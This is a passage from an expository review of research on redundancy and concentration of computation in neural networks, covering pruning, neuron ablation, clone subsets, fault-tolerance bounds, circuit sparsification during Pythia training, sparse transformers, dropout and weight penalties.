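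Dixit and colleagues conclude that unregularised networks are more robust to internal failures. This is true if the most important neurons fail. Forty random failures would include only about eight of the 40 most important neurons, and most of the other failures would hardly matter in a regularised network. The experiment therefore doesn't show which kind of network is more robust to random failures.

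The index of distributed computation, D, fell as the networks became wider, whether they were trained with L1, L2 or no regularisation. It fell most under L1 and L2, and was always highest without regularisation. Part of the decline could be due to the effect of width on D. The gap between regularised and unregularised networks of the same width is better evidence that regularisation concentrates the task, because width is held constant.

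In 100-neuron networks, L1 regularisation produced hubs, a few neurons that contributed heavily to recognising several digits, while most other neurons contributed little. Without regularisation, the contributions were more even, but some neurons improved accuracy on certain digits and reduced it on others.

D was lowest for the digit 1 and highest for the digit 9. Dixit and colleagues attribute this to complexity, since a 1 is roughly a straight line and a 9 has curves. That is plausible, but a higher D does not mean that a digit needs more neurons. Digits that look alike also relied on similar neurons. In 50-neuron networks, the contributions for 4 and 9 were strongly correlated, as were those for 3 and 8.

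Dixit and colleagues also checked whether important neurons have large weights, as many pruning methods assume. Without regularisation, a neuron's Shapley value had almost no correlation with its average absolute weight in networks of up to 50 neurons, but the correlation rose in wider networks. With regularisation, especially L1, the correlation was high at every width. One explanation they suggest for the effect of width is that every neuron contributes when there are barely enough, whereas a few can dominate and acquire larger weights when there are plenty. Pruning neurons by weight would therefore be risky in a small, unregularised network.

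### What the extra neurons do

Casper and colleagues studied what happens to the extra units when a network gets wider. They trained image classifiers and small MLPs at widths from a quarter to four times the standard size, and looked for two kinds of "frivolous" unit.

Prunable units are those the network can lose without its output changing much. To estimate their number, the researchers ablated random sets of units and recorded how many they could remove before 20% of the predicted labels changed. In convolutional layers, they counted each position in a filter's output as a separate unit.

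The researchers called a unit redundant if its activations could be calculated as a weighted sum of other activations in the same layer. They treated each whole filter as one unit. They found how many dimensions were needed to explain 95% of the variation in a layer's activations, and counted the units beyond that number as redundant.

A unit can be redundant in this sense without being prunable. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation, u, and their output weights are 5 and −4. Together they contribute u, so a single neuron with the same activation and a weight of 1 could replace both. But if we ablate one, the contribution becomes 5u or −4u, so we can't remove either without adjusting the other's weight.

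When Casper and colleagues doubled a network's width, the number of frivolous units usually more than doubled. The exceptions were redundant units in Inception-v3 and prunable units in a ResNet56 trained on random labels. Dropout, weight decay and data augmentation affected the trend only modestly.

The number of non-frivolous units also grew, but by a smaller proportion. For example, if a layer grew from 100 to 200 units and its frivolous units increased from 30 to 75, the others would increase from 70 to 125. Widening a network therefore adds more than frivolous units. Frivolous units also increased when networks memorised random labels, so their presence doesn't show that a network has learned a general rule.

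Extra neurons can also be useful copies. In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) kept a random group of neurons in an image classifier's last hidden layer and set the others to zero, using 500 random groups of each size. They left the readout unchanged, so this tests whether the network itself can classify images with the remaining neurons, unlike the earlier probing experiments on random subsets.

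Above a critical size, a random group of neurons classified almost every training image correctly. Its error on new images was about the same as that of a whole network trained with the same number of neurons in its last hidden layer. Doimo and colleagues call such groups clones.

| Task | Neurons in the layer | Approximate size of a clone | Clones that fit in the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even MNIST digits | 512 | 50 | 10 |
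| CIFAR10 | 512 | 100 | 5 |
| CIFAR100 | 1,024 | 200 | 5 |

Random groups work at these sizes, so carefully chosen groups could be smaller. The clones carried nearly the same information, but each had small random errors that were largely independent of the others', so averaging over more neurons reduced the effect of these errors. Above the critical size, quadrupling the number of neurons roughly halved the gap between the group's error and that of an ensemble of 20 wide networks. The extra neurons were therefore redundant in that the network could work without them, but they improved its accuracy.

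Clones formed only when the researchers trained the network with weight decay until it made no errors on its training data. They found none in ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, even after widening its last hidden layer to 8,192 neurons, because it still misclassified about 8% of the training images. Weight decay does not guarantee clones. It works much like L2 regularisation, yet the networks that Dixit and colleagues trained with L2 regularisation failed without their top 40 neurons.

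Extra neurons can also make an answer more precise. In *A Resource Model for Neural Scaling Laws* (2024), Song, Liu and colleagues trained a network with 1,000 hidden neurons to calculate x², with penalties on the weights. As they emphasized accuracy more relative to the penalties, more neurons became active. The squared error was roughly proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of neurons whose activation varied with the input.

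They found that, unlike in the clones, this did not come from averaging independent errors. If the error keeps falling as neurons are added, the minimum number of neurons for the task depends on the precision required.

Song and colleagues then trained the network to calculate two squares at once, with errors on the first counting three times as much as errors on the second. The network used about 2.35 times as many neurons for the first square as for the second, and this ratio stayed nearly constant as the total number in use increased. No neuron contributed to both squares.

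They hypothesise that widening a network increases the neurons for every subtask by the same factor. These experiments do not test that directly, because they varied only the emphasis on accuracy and kept the network at 1,000 hidden neurons. It is also unclear whether the result applies to networks with too few neurons to give each subtask its own.

In another experiment, the network calculated the distance between two points, which requires adding two squared differences and then taking the square root. As neurons were added, the error fell faster than 1/N at first, then in proportion to 1/N. Song and colleagues suggest that the first additional neurons introduced new functions, while later ones repeated existing functions to improve precision.

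### How many failures spare neurons can absorb

*When Neurons Fail* (El Mhamdi and Guerraoui, 2017) calculates how many neurons a network can lose while its error is guaranteed to stay within a chosen limit. A network that meets this limit with the fewest possible neurons cannot safely lose any. If it could, the remaining neurons would form a smaller network that also met the limit. Spare neurons protect a larger network only if they can make up for the ones that fail.

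For a network with one hidden layer and activations between 0 and 1, the guarantee is:

number of failures ≤ (ε − ε′) / w

Here ε is the largest acceptable error, ε′ is the largest error of the intact network, and w is the largest absolute output weight. Each failed neuron changes the output by at most w. If ε = 0.1, ε′ = 0.02 and w = 0.01, any eight neurons can fail without the error exceeding 0.1.

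The same reasoning applies to the ten-neuron XOR network. Its activations can exceed 1, so we replace w with the largest change that one neuron can cause, which is 0.4. An output can move by up to 0.5 without changing the answer. Dividing 0.5 by 0.4 gives 1.25, so the network still answers correctly after losing any one neuron. Losing two copies of h2 gives a wrong answer, but the network can lose five neurons if they are two copies of h1 and three of h2. A small sufficient subset shows how many neurons a network can lose when they are chosen well, while this guarantee holds whichever neurons are lost.

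In networks with several layers, a failure in an early layer affects every neuron in the next. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's bound multiplies the possible error at each later layer by the number of working neurons, the largest incoming weight and the maximum slope of the activation function. Networks with small weights and gentle slopes can therefore tolerate more failures. The bound also covers faulty neurons that send wrong values instead of outputting nothing, but only if those values have a limit, because a single neuron sending unlimited values can ruin the output of any network.

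Adding neurons improves the guarantee only if the computation is spread across them. If we replace every hidden neuron with two copies and halve the output weights, the network can tolerate twice as many failures because its largest output weight is half as large. Adding idle neurons leaves that weight unchanged, so the guarantee stays the same. This is why having 160 dispensable neurons did not make the regularised digit classifiers able to tolerate the loss of the other 40.

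## How training makes a task more concentrated or more redundant

Two networks of the same size can divide the same task very differently among their neurons. In the digit classifiers, adding a weight penalty made the top 40 neurons far more important. The division can also depend on how long training continues, whether researchers limit the number of active neurons or connections, whether they use dropout, and whether the network memorises its examples.

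### Longer training

A language model can learn a task early in training and then rely on fewer and fewer neurons for it. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) tracked verb agreement during the training of two sizes of Pythia, a family of models whose developers published copies saved throughout training. They examined one run of Pythia-1B (131,072 MLP neurons) and ten runs of Pythia-410M (98,304 MLP neurons) with different random seeds.

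A model got a test item right only if it preferred "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". At step 512, every model got less than 2% of these pairs right. By step 2,000 of 143,000, Pythia-1B got 99.0% right and the median Pythia-410M run got 96.9%. Both scores were slightly lower at the end of training.

At each checkpoint, the researchers used RelP to rank the MLP neurons at the subject ("key" or "keys"), then found the smallest number of top-ranked neurons that scored at least 50% on two tests. The first, necessity, is the proportion of the model's preference for the correct verb that disappears when the neurons are mean-ablated. For the second, they gave the neurons their activations from the other sentence of the pair and measured how far the model's preference moved towards the other verb.

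Yao and colleagues call the second measure sufficiency, although the rest of the model runs normally during the test. A high score shows that the neurons can control the choice of verb, but not that the model could choose correctly with the other neurons ablated.

| Model | Step 2,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 18,000 | 50,000 | 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 555 | 83 | 42 | 21 | 41 | 31 |
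| Pythia-410M, median of eight runs | 473 | 154 | 51 | 20 | 16 | 14 |
| Pythia-410M, seed 1 | 462 | 170 | 85 | 22 | 12 | 6 |
| Pythia-410M, seed 9 | 472 | 154 | 47 | 24 | 36 | 58 |
| Pythia-410M, seed 4 | 446 | 357 | 349 | 160 | 35 | 255 |

The counts are estimates, because the researchers tested only powers of two and interpolated between them. The median leaves out seeds 3 and 4, whose training error spiked partway through. Their neuron counts jumped at the same time. Seed 4 also lost much of its ability to make verbs agree and relearned it with mostly different neurons. Only one of its 35 neurons from step 50,000 was still in the final set of 255.

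In the other runs, the smaller sets mostly consisted of neurons from the larger ones. All 21 neurons in Pythia-1B's set at step 18,000 had been among the 42 at step 8,000, and 18 of them were still in the final set. The attention heads changed more. Two heads in layer 15 carried most of the information about the subject early in training, but a head in layer 13 had become the most important by step 18,000.

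These counts do not show whether the early neurons were redundant, because hundreds of neurons that each contribute a little would give a high count, and so would hundreds of partial copies. The threshold also matters. When the researchers required 70% instead of 50%, Pythia-1B's count rose again at the end of training. They think this is because the final model relies more on neurons at the last token, which this count leaves out.

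They therefore also built a circuit for the final Pythia-1B that includes the last token. It has one attention head and 18 neurons, ten at the subject and eight at the last token. The model's preference for the correct verb, measured as a difference in log probability, was 3.48. Ablating the circuit lowered it to 0.76, a necessity of 78%. Swapping in the activations from the other sentence moved it to −2.29, 83% of the way to that sentence's value of −3.48.

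The circuit also worked on sentences from Wikipedia, but failed when an adverb such as "often" came before the verb. It only partly explains agreement, because the researchers chose some neurons by hand and left out the first MLP layer, which damages the model's predictions in general when ablated. The 18 neurons are therefore not directly comparable with the roughly 200 in Llama, which came much closer to reproducing the full effect of the MLP neurons.

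Yao and colleagues do not know why the number of neurons falls. They suggest that the first circuit forms from whatever features happen to be useful, then helps a more specialised one to form. Their evidence covers one grammatical task in English, in models with up to a billion parameters.

### Limiting the number of active neurons

Researchers can also force a network to use few neurons at a time. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer language model on simple children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the eight largest activations at each token and sets the rest to zero. At most 40 of the model's 40,960 neurons are therefore active at any token.

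The circuit search used 16 prompts where the model gave one next word a probability of at least 80%. A circuit passed if that word kept at least 95% of its original probability when all MLP neurons outside the circuit were set to zero. Fifteen prompts had a passing circuit of 50 neurons or fewer, and the median size was 12. The table shows five of the prompts.

| Prompt | Next word | Neurons in circuit | Share of probability left without the circuit |
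|---|---|---|---|
| She brushed her hair and looked in the | mirror | 3 | 91% |
| She drank the hot soup and felt much | better | 10 | 4% |
| Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to | eat | 11 | 20% |
| She put on her shoes and ran out the | door | 49 | 2% |
| He wrapped the gift in colorful shiny | paper | none found up to 50 | not applicable |

Three neurons were sufficient to produce "mirror", but they were hardly necessary, so other neurons must be able to produce it too. Limiting the number of active neurons therefore does not eliminate redundancy. The attention heads stayed on throughout, as in most of the earlier experiments.

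Korznikov and colleagues found small circuits in the sparse model. They do not report circuit sizes for an ordinary model trained on the same stories, so their result does not establish how much smaller the limit made the circuits.

The limit has a cost in width. The researchers trained 35 models with different widths and limits, and found that the prediction error approximately followed this formula:

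error = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

Here K is the number of active neurons per layer, and M is the number of neurons per layer divided by 256. Reducing K from 64 to 8 raises the error by about 3%, and making the layers about 2.3 times as wide cancels the increase. An ordinary model with no limit on active neurons needed 1,024 neurons per layer to match the error of the main sparse model, which uses fewer neurons at a time but has eight times as many in each layer.

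In another experiment, the researchers trained a narrower, ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. When a given sparse neuron was active, about 20 neurons in the narrow layer accounted for 80% of that layer's average activation. Each neuron in the narrow layer was associated with about 150 sparse neurons. A function that has its own neuron in a wide layer can therefore involve many neurons in a narrow one, as superposition predicts. But these figures measure activity, so they do not show that all 20 neurons are necessary.

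### Limiting the number of connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) limited the connections instead. They trained models to predict Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream, which made the model less likely to spread a concept over many channels. They also limited activations, but less strictly, leaving about one in four nonzero.

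The researchers tested 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they trained a mask to find a small circuit that still performed well when they mean-ablated everything else. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one without the limit on weights) that had a similar error on Python code. Ablating the sparse model's circuits severely damaged performance, so they were necessary as well as sufficient.

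The circuit for quotation marks uses only two MLP neurons and one attention head. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and the other has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. The attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string.

Gao and colleagues measured circuit size mainly by the number of connections, so the 16-fold difference does not mean the circuits had one-sixteenth as many neurons. A model with few connections might also have smaller circuits simply because it has fewer connections to include.

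*Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) illustrates this problem in a vision transformer that researchers pruned after training. Its circuits had about three times fewer weights after 70% of the model's weights were removed, and about nine times fewer after 90% were removed. Removing weights evenly would shrink a circuit by about 3.3 and 10 times, so the circuits did not take up a smaller share of the remaining weights, and pruning did not concentrate the model's tasks. Training with few connections from the start may work differently, but these two studies used different models and tasks, so they do not settle the question.

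With the total number of parameters fixed, removing more connections made the circuits in Gao's models smaller but the models less capable. Making the models larger improved this trade-off. But Gao and colleagues describe such models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and consider them unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They also had difficulty keeping the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses models with about 416 million parameters, but at most 90% of their weights are zero, a much milder restriction than setting 999 in 1,000 to zero.

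### Dropout

Training with dropout can create copies of a neuron, because spreading an output across copies reduces the error that dropout causes. Suppose an output should be 1, a single neuron supplies it, and dropout switches each neuron off half the time. Training software usually doubles the remaining activations to keep the average the same, so the output is either 0 or 2, and the average squared error is 1. With four copies of the neuron, each supplying a quarter of the output, the error falls to 0.25.

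Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022), in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, tested whether dropout has this effect. They measured redundancy with information theory, which calculates how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The information that two neurons provide about a target has up to three components:

- Redundant information is available from either neuron alone.
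- Unique information is available from only one of the neurons.
- Synergistic information is available only from both neurons together.

The table gives the amounts in bits for three simple cases, where A and B are independent random bits.

| First neuron, second neuron | Target | Redundant | Unique | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B | A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A, B | A XOR B | 0 | 0 | 1 |

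Unlike the redundancy and synergy scores described earlier, which come from ablation, these quantities come only from observing the neurons' activity.

Proca and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of ten neurons each, using dropout rates of 0, 10%, 30% and 50%. Some networks learned XOR, and others learned to copy the first of two input bits and ignore the second. For each pair of neurons in a layer, the researchers calculated the information the pair carried about the next layer's activity, then averaged over all pairs. Redundancy in the hidden layers rose with dropout on both tasks.

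They then set neurons to zero one after another, starting with either the most or the least synergistic. Networks trained with more dropout could lose more of their least synergistic neurons without harm. On the copying task, these networks kept working until more than half of their neurons were zeroed, even when the most synergistic were zeroed first. On XOR, performance still fell quickly when the most synergistic were zeroed first. Dropout therefore made the XOR networks more redundant, but they still depended on particular neurons.

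This fits the ten-neuron XOR example, where the network needs both kinds of neuron no matter how many copies of each it has. But the experiment used networks with only 20 hidden neurons, and the effect may be weaker in larger ones. Dropout made almost no difference in the image classifiers that Nanda, Speicher and colleagues probed, and McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in models trained without dropout.

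### Memorising and generalising

A network can get every training example right by learning a rule that also works on new examples, or by memorising the answers. In *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, Morcos and Barrett (2018) of DeepMind describe deleting larger and larger groups of neurons from image classifiers. Networks that could classify new images tolerated the deletions much better than networks that had only memorised their training images.

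One possible reason is that memorised answers have less in common. If different neurons store the answers for different images, deleting any of those neurons causes some errors. A general rule can work for many images at once, leaving other neurons idle or available as copies. Tolerance of random deletions does not distinguish idle neurons from copies, so the result does not show that generalising networks spread a task over more neurons. The result is therefore compatible with the Pythia experiments, where fewer neurons were involved in agreement as training continued. Casper and colleagues also found spare neurons in networks that had memorised random labels, so spare neurons are not unique to generalising networks.

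The DeepMind researchers also found that neurons with an obvious preference, such as "cat neurons", were no more important than neurons with confusing responses. They measured importance by how much performance fell on the whole classification task, which can hide the importance of specialised neurons. In a classifier with 1,000 equally common classes, a neuron that is essential for one class and irrelevant to the others can change overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. The ablations that Melander and colleagues later used to target single classes in ResNet-50 would barely change this measure.

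### Weight penalties

Researchers disagree about what weight penalties do. Hod, Filan and colleagues expect L2 regularisation to encourage each neuron to depend on many neurons in the previous layer (*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, 2021), but Dixit and colleagues found that L2 concentrated digit recognition in fewer neurons.

Hod's claim is about how many inputs each neuron uses, while Dixit's is about how evenly the neurons contribute to the network's accuracy. Both could be true of a network with 200 hidden neurons if only 40 of them mattered and each of those 40 used most of the pixels in the image. The claims overlap at the readout, where Hod's argument implies that each output should depend on many hidden neurons, but both could still hold there if 40 counts as many.

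The effect of L2 also depends on which weights the penalty covers. Suppose a ReLU neuron has one positive input, with an incoming weight a and an outgoing weight b. It contributes a × b times its input, and we call a × b its strength. A total strength of 1 can come from one neuron with a = b = 1, or from four neurons, each with a = b = 0.5. The table compares the lowest-penalty ways to reach this total. Its first column of penalties assumes that the neurons already exist, each with an activation of 1, and that the penalty applies only to their outgoing weights.

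| Arrangement | L2, outgoing weights only | L2, all weights | L1, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron with a strength of 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Four neurons with a strength of 0.25 each | 0.25 | 2 | 4 |

If the neurons already exist, the L2 penalty is lowest when the network uses all four, which supports Hod's expectation. But if the penalty also covers the weights needed to create the copies, the L2 penalty is the same for one neuron as for four, while the L1 penalty is lower for one. In both cases, a neuron that does nothing useful still adds to the penalty, so training tends to shrink its weights. This could explain why Dixit and colleagues found concentration under both penalties, and a slightly stronger effect under L1. Exact copies do not increase the L2 penalty, which could also explain why Doimo and colleagues found redundant groups of neurons in networks trained with weight decay.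 This calculation is simplified, and real networks have many inputs and layers.

Hod and colleagues compared image classifiers trained with both L2 and dropout to classifiers trained with neither, so any difference could come from dropout rather than L2. They divided the neurons into clusters, based on either their weights or the correlations between their activations, and measured how much accuracy fell when they ablated each cluster. They did not count how many inputs each neuron used.

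They expected the unregularised classifiers to have less redundancy, and the results only partly fit. Under all four clustering methods, removing the average cluster did more damage, relative to removing a random group of the same size, in the unregularised classifiers than in the regularised ones. But a second statistic, which measures whether unusually many clusters are important, was higher in the unregularised classifiers under two methods and lower under the other two.

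Dixit and colleagues tested L2 separately, but only in digit classifiers with a single hidden layer of at most 200 neurons. To test both claims directly, researchers could train larger networks without dropout, some with L2 and some without, and measure how many inputs each neuron depends on and how the Shapley values are distributed.
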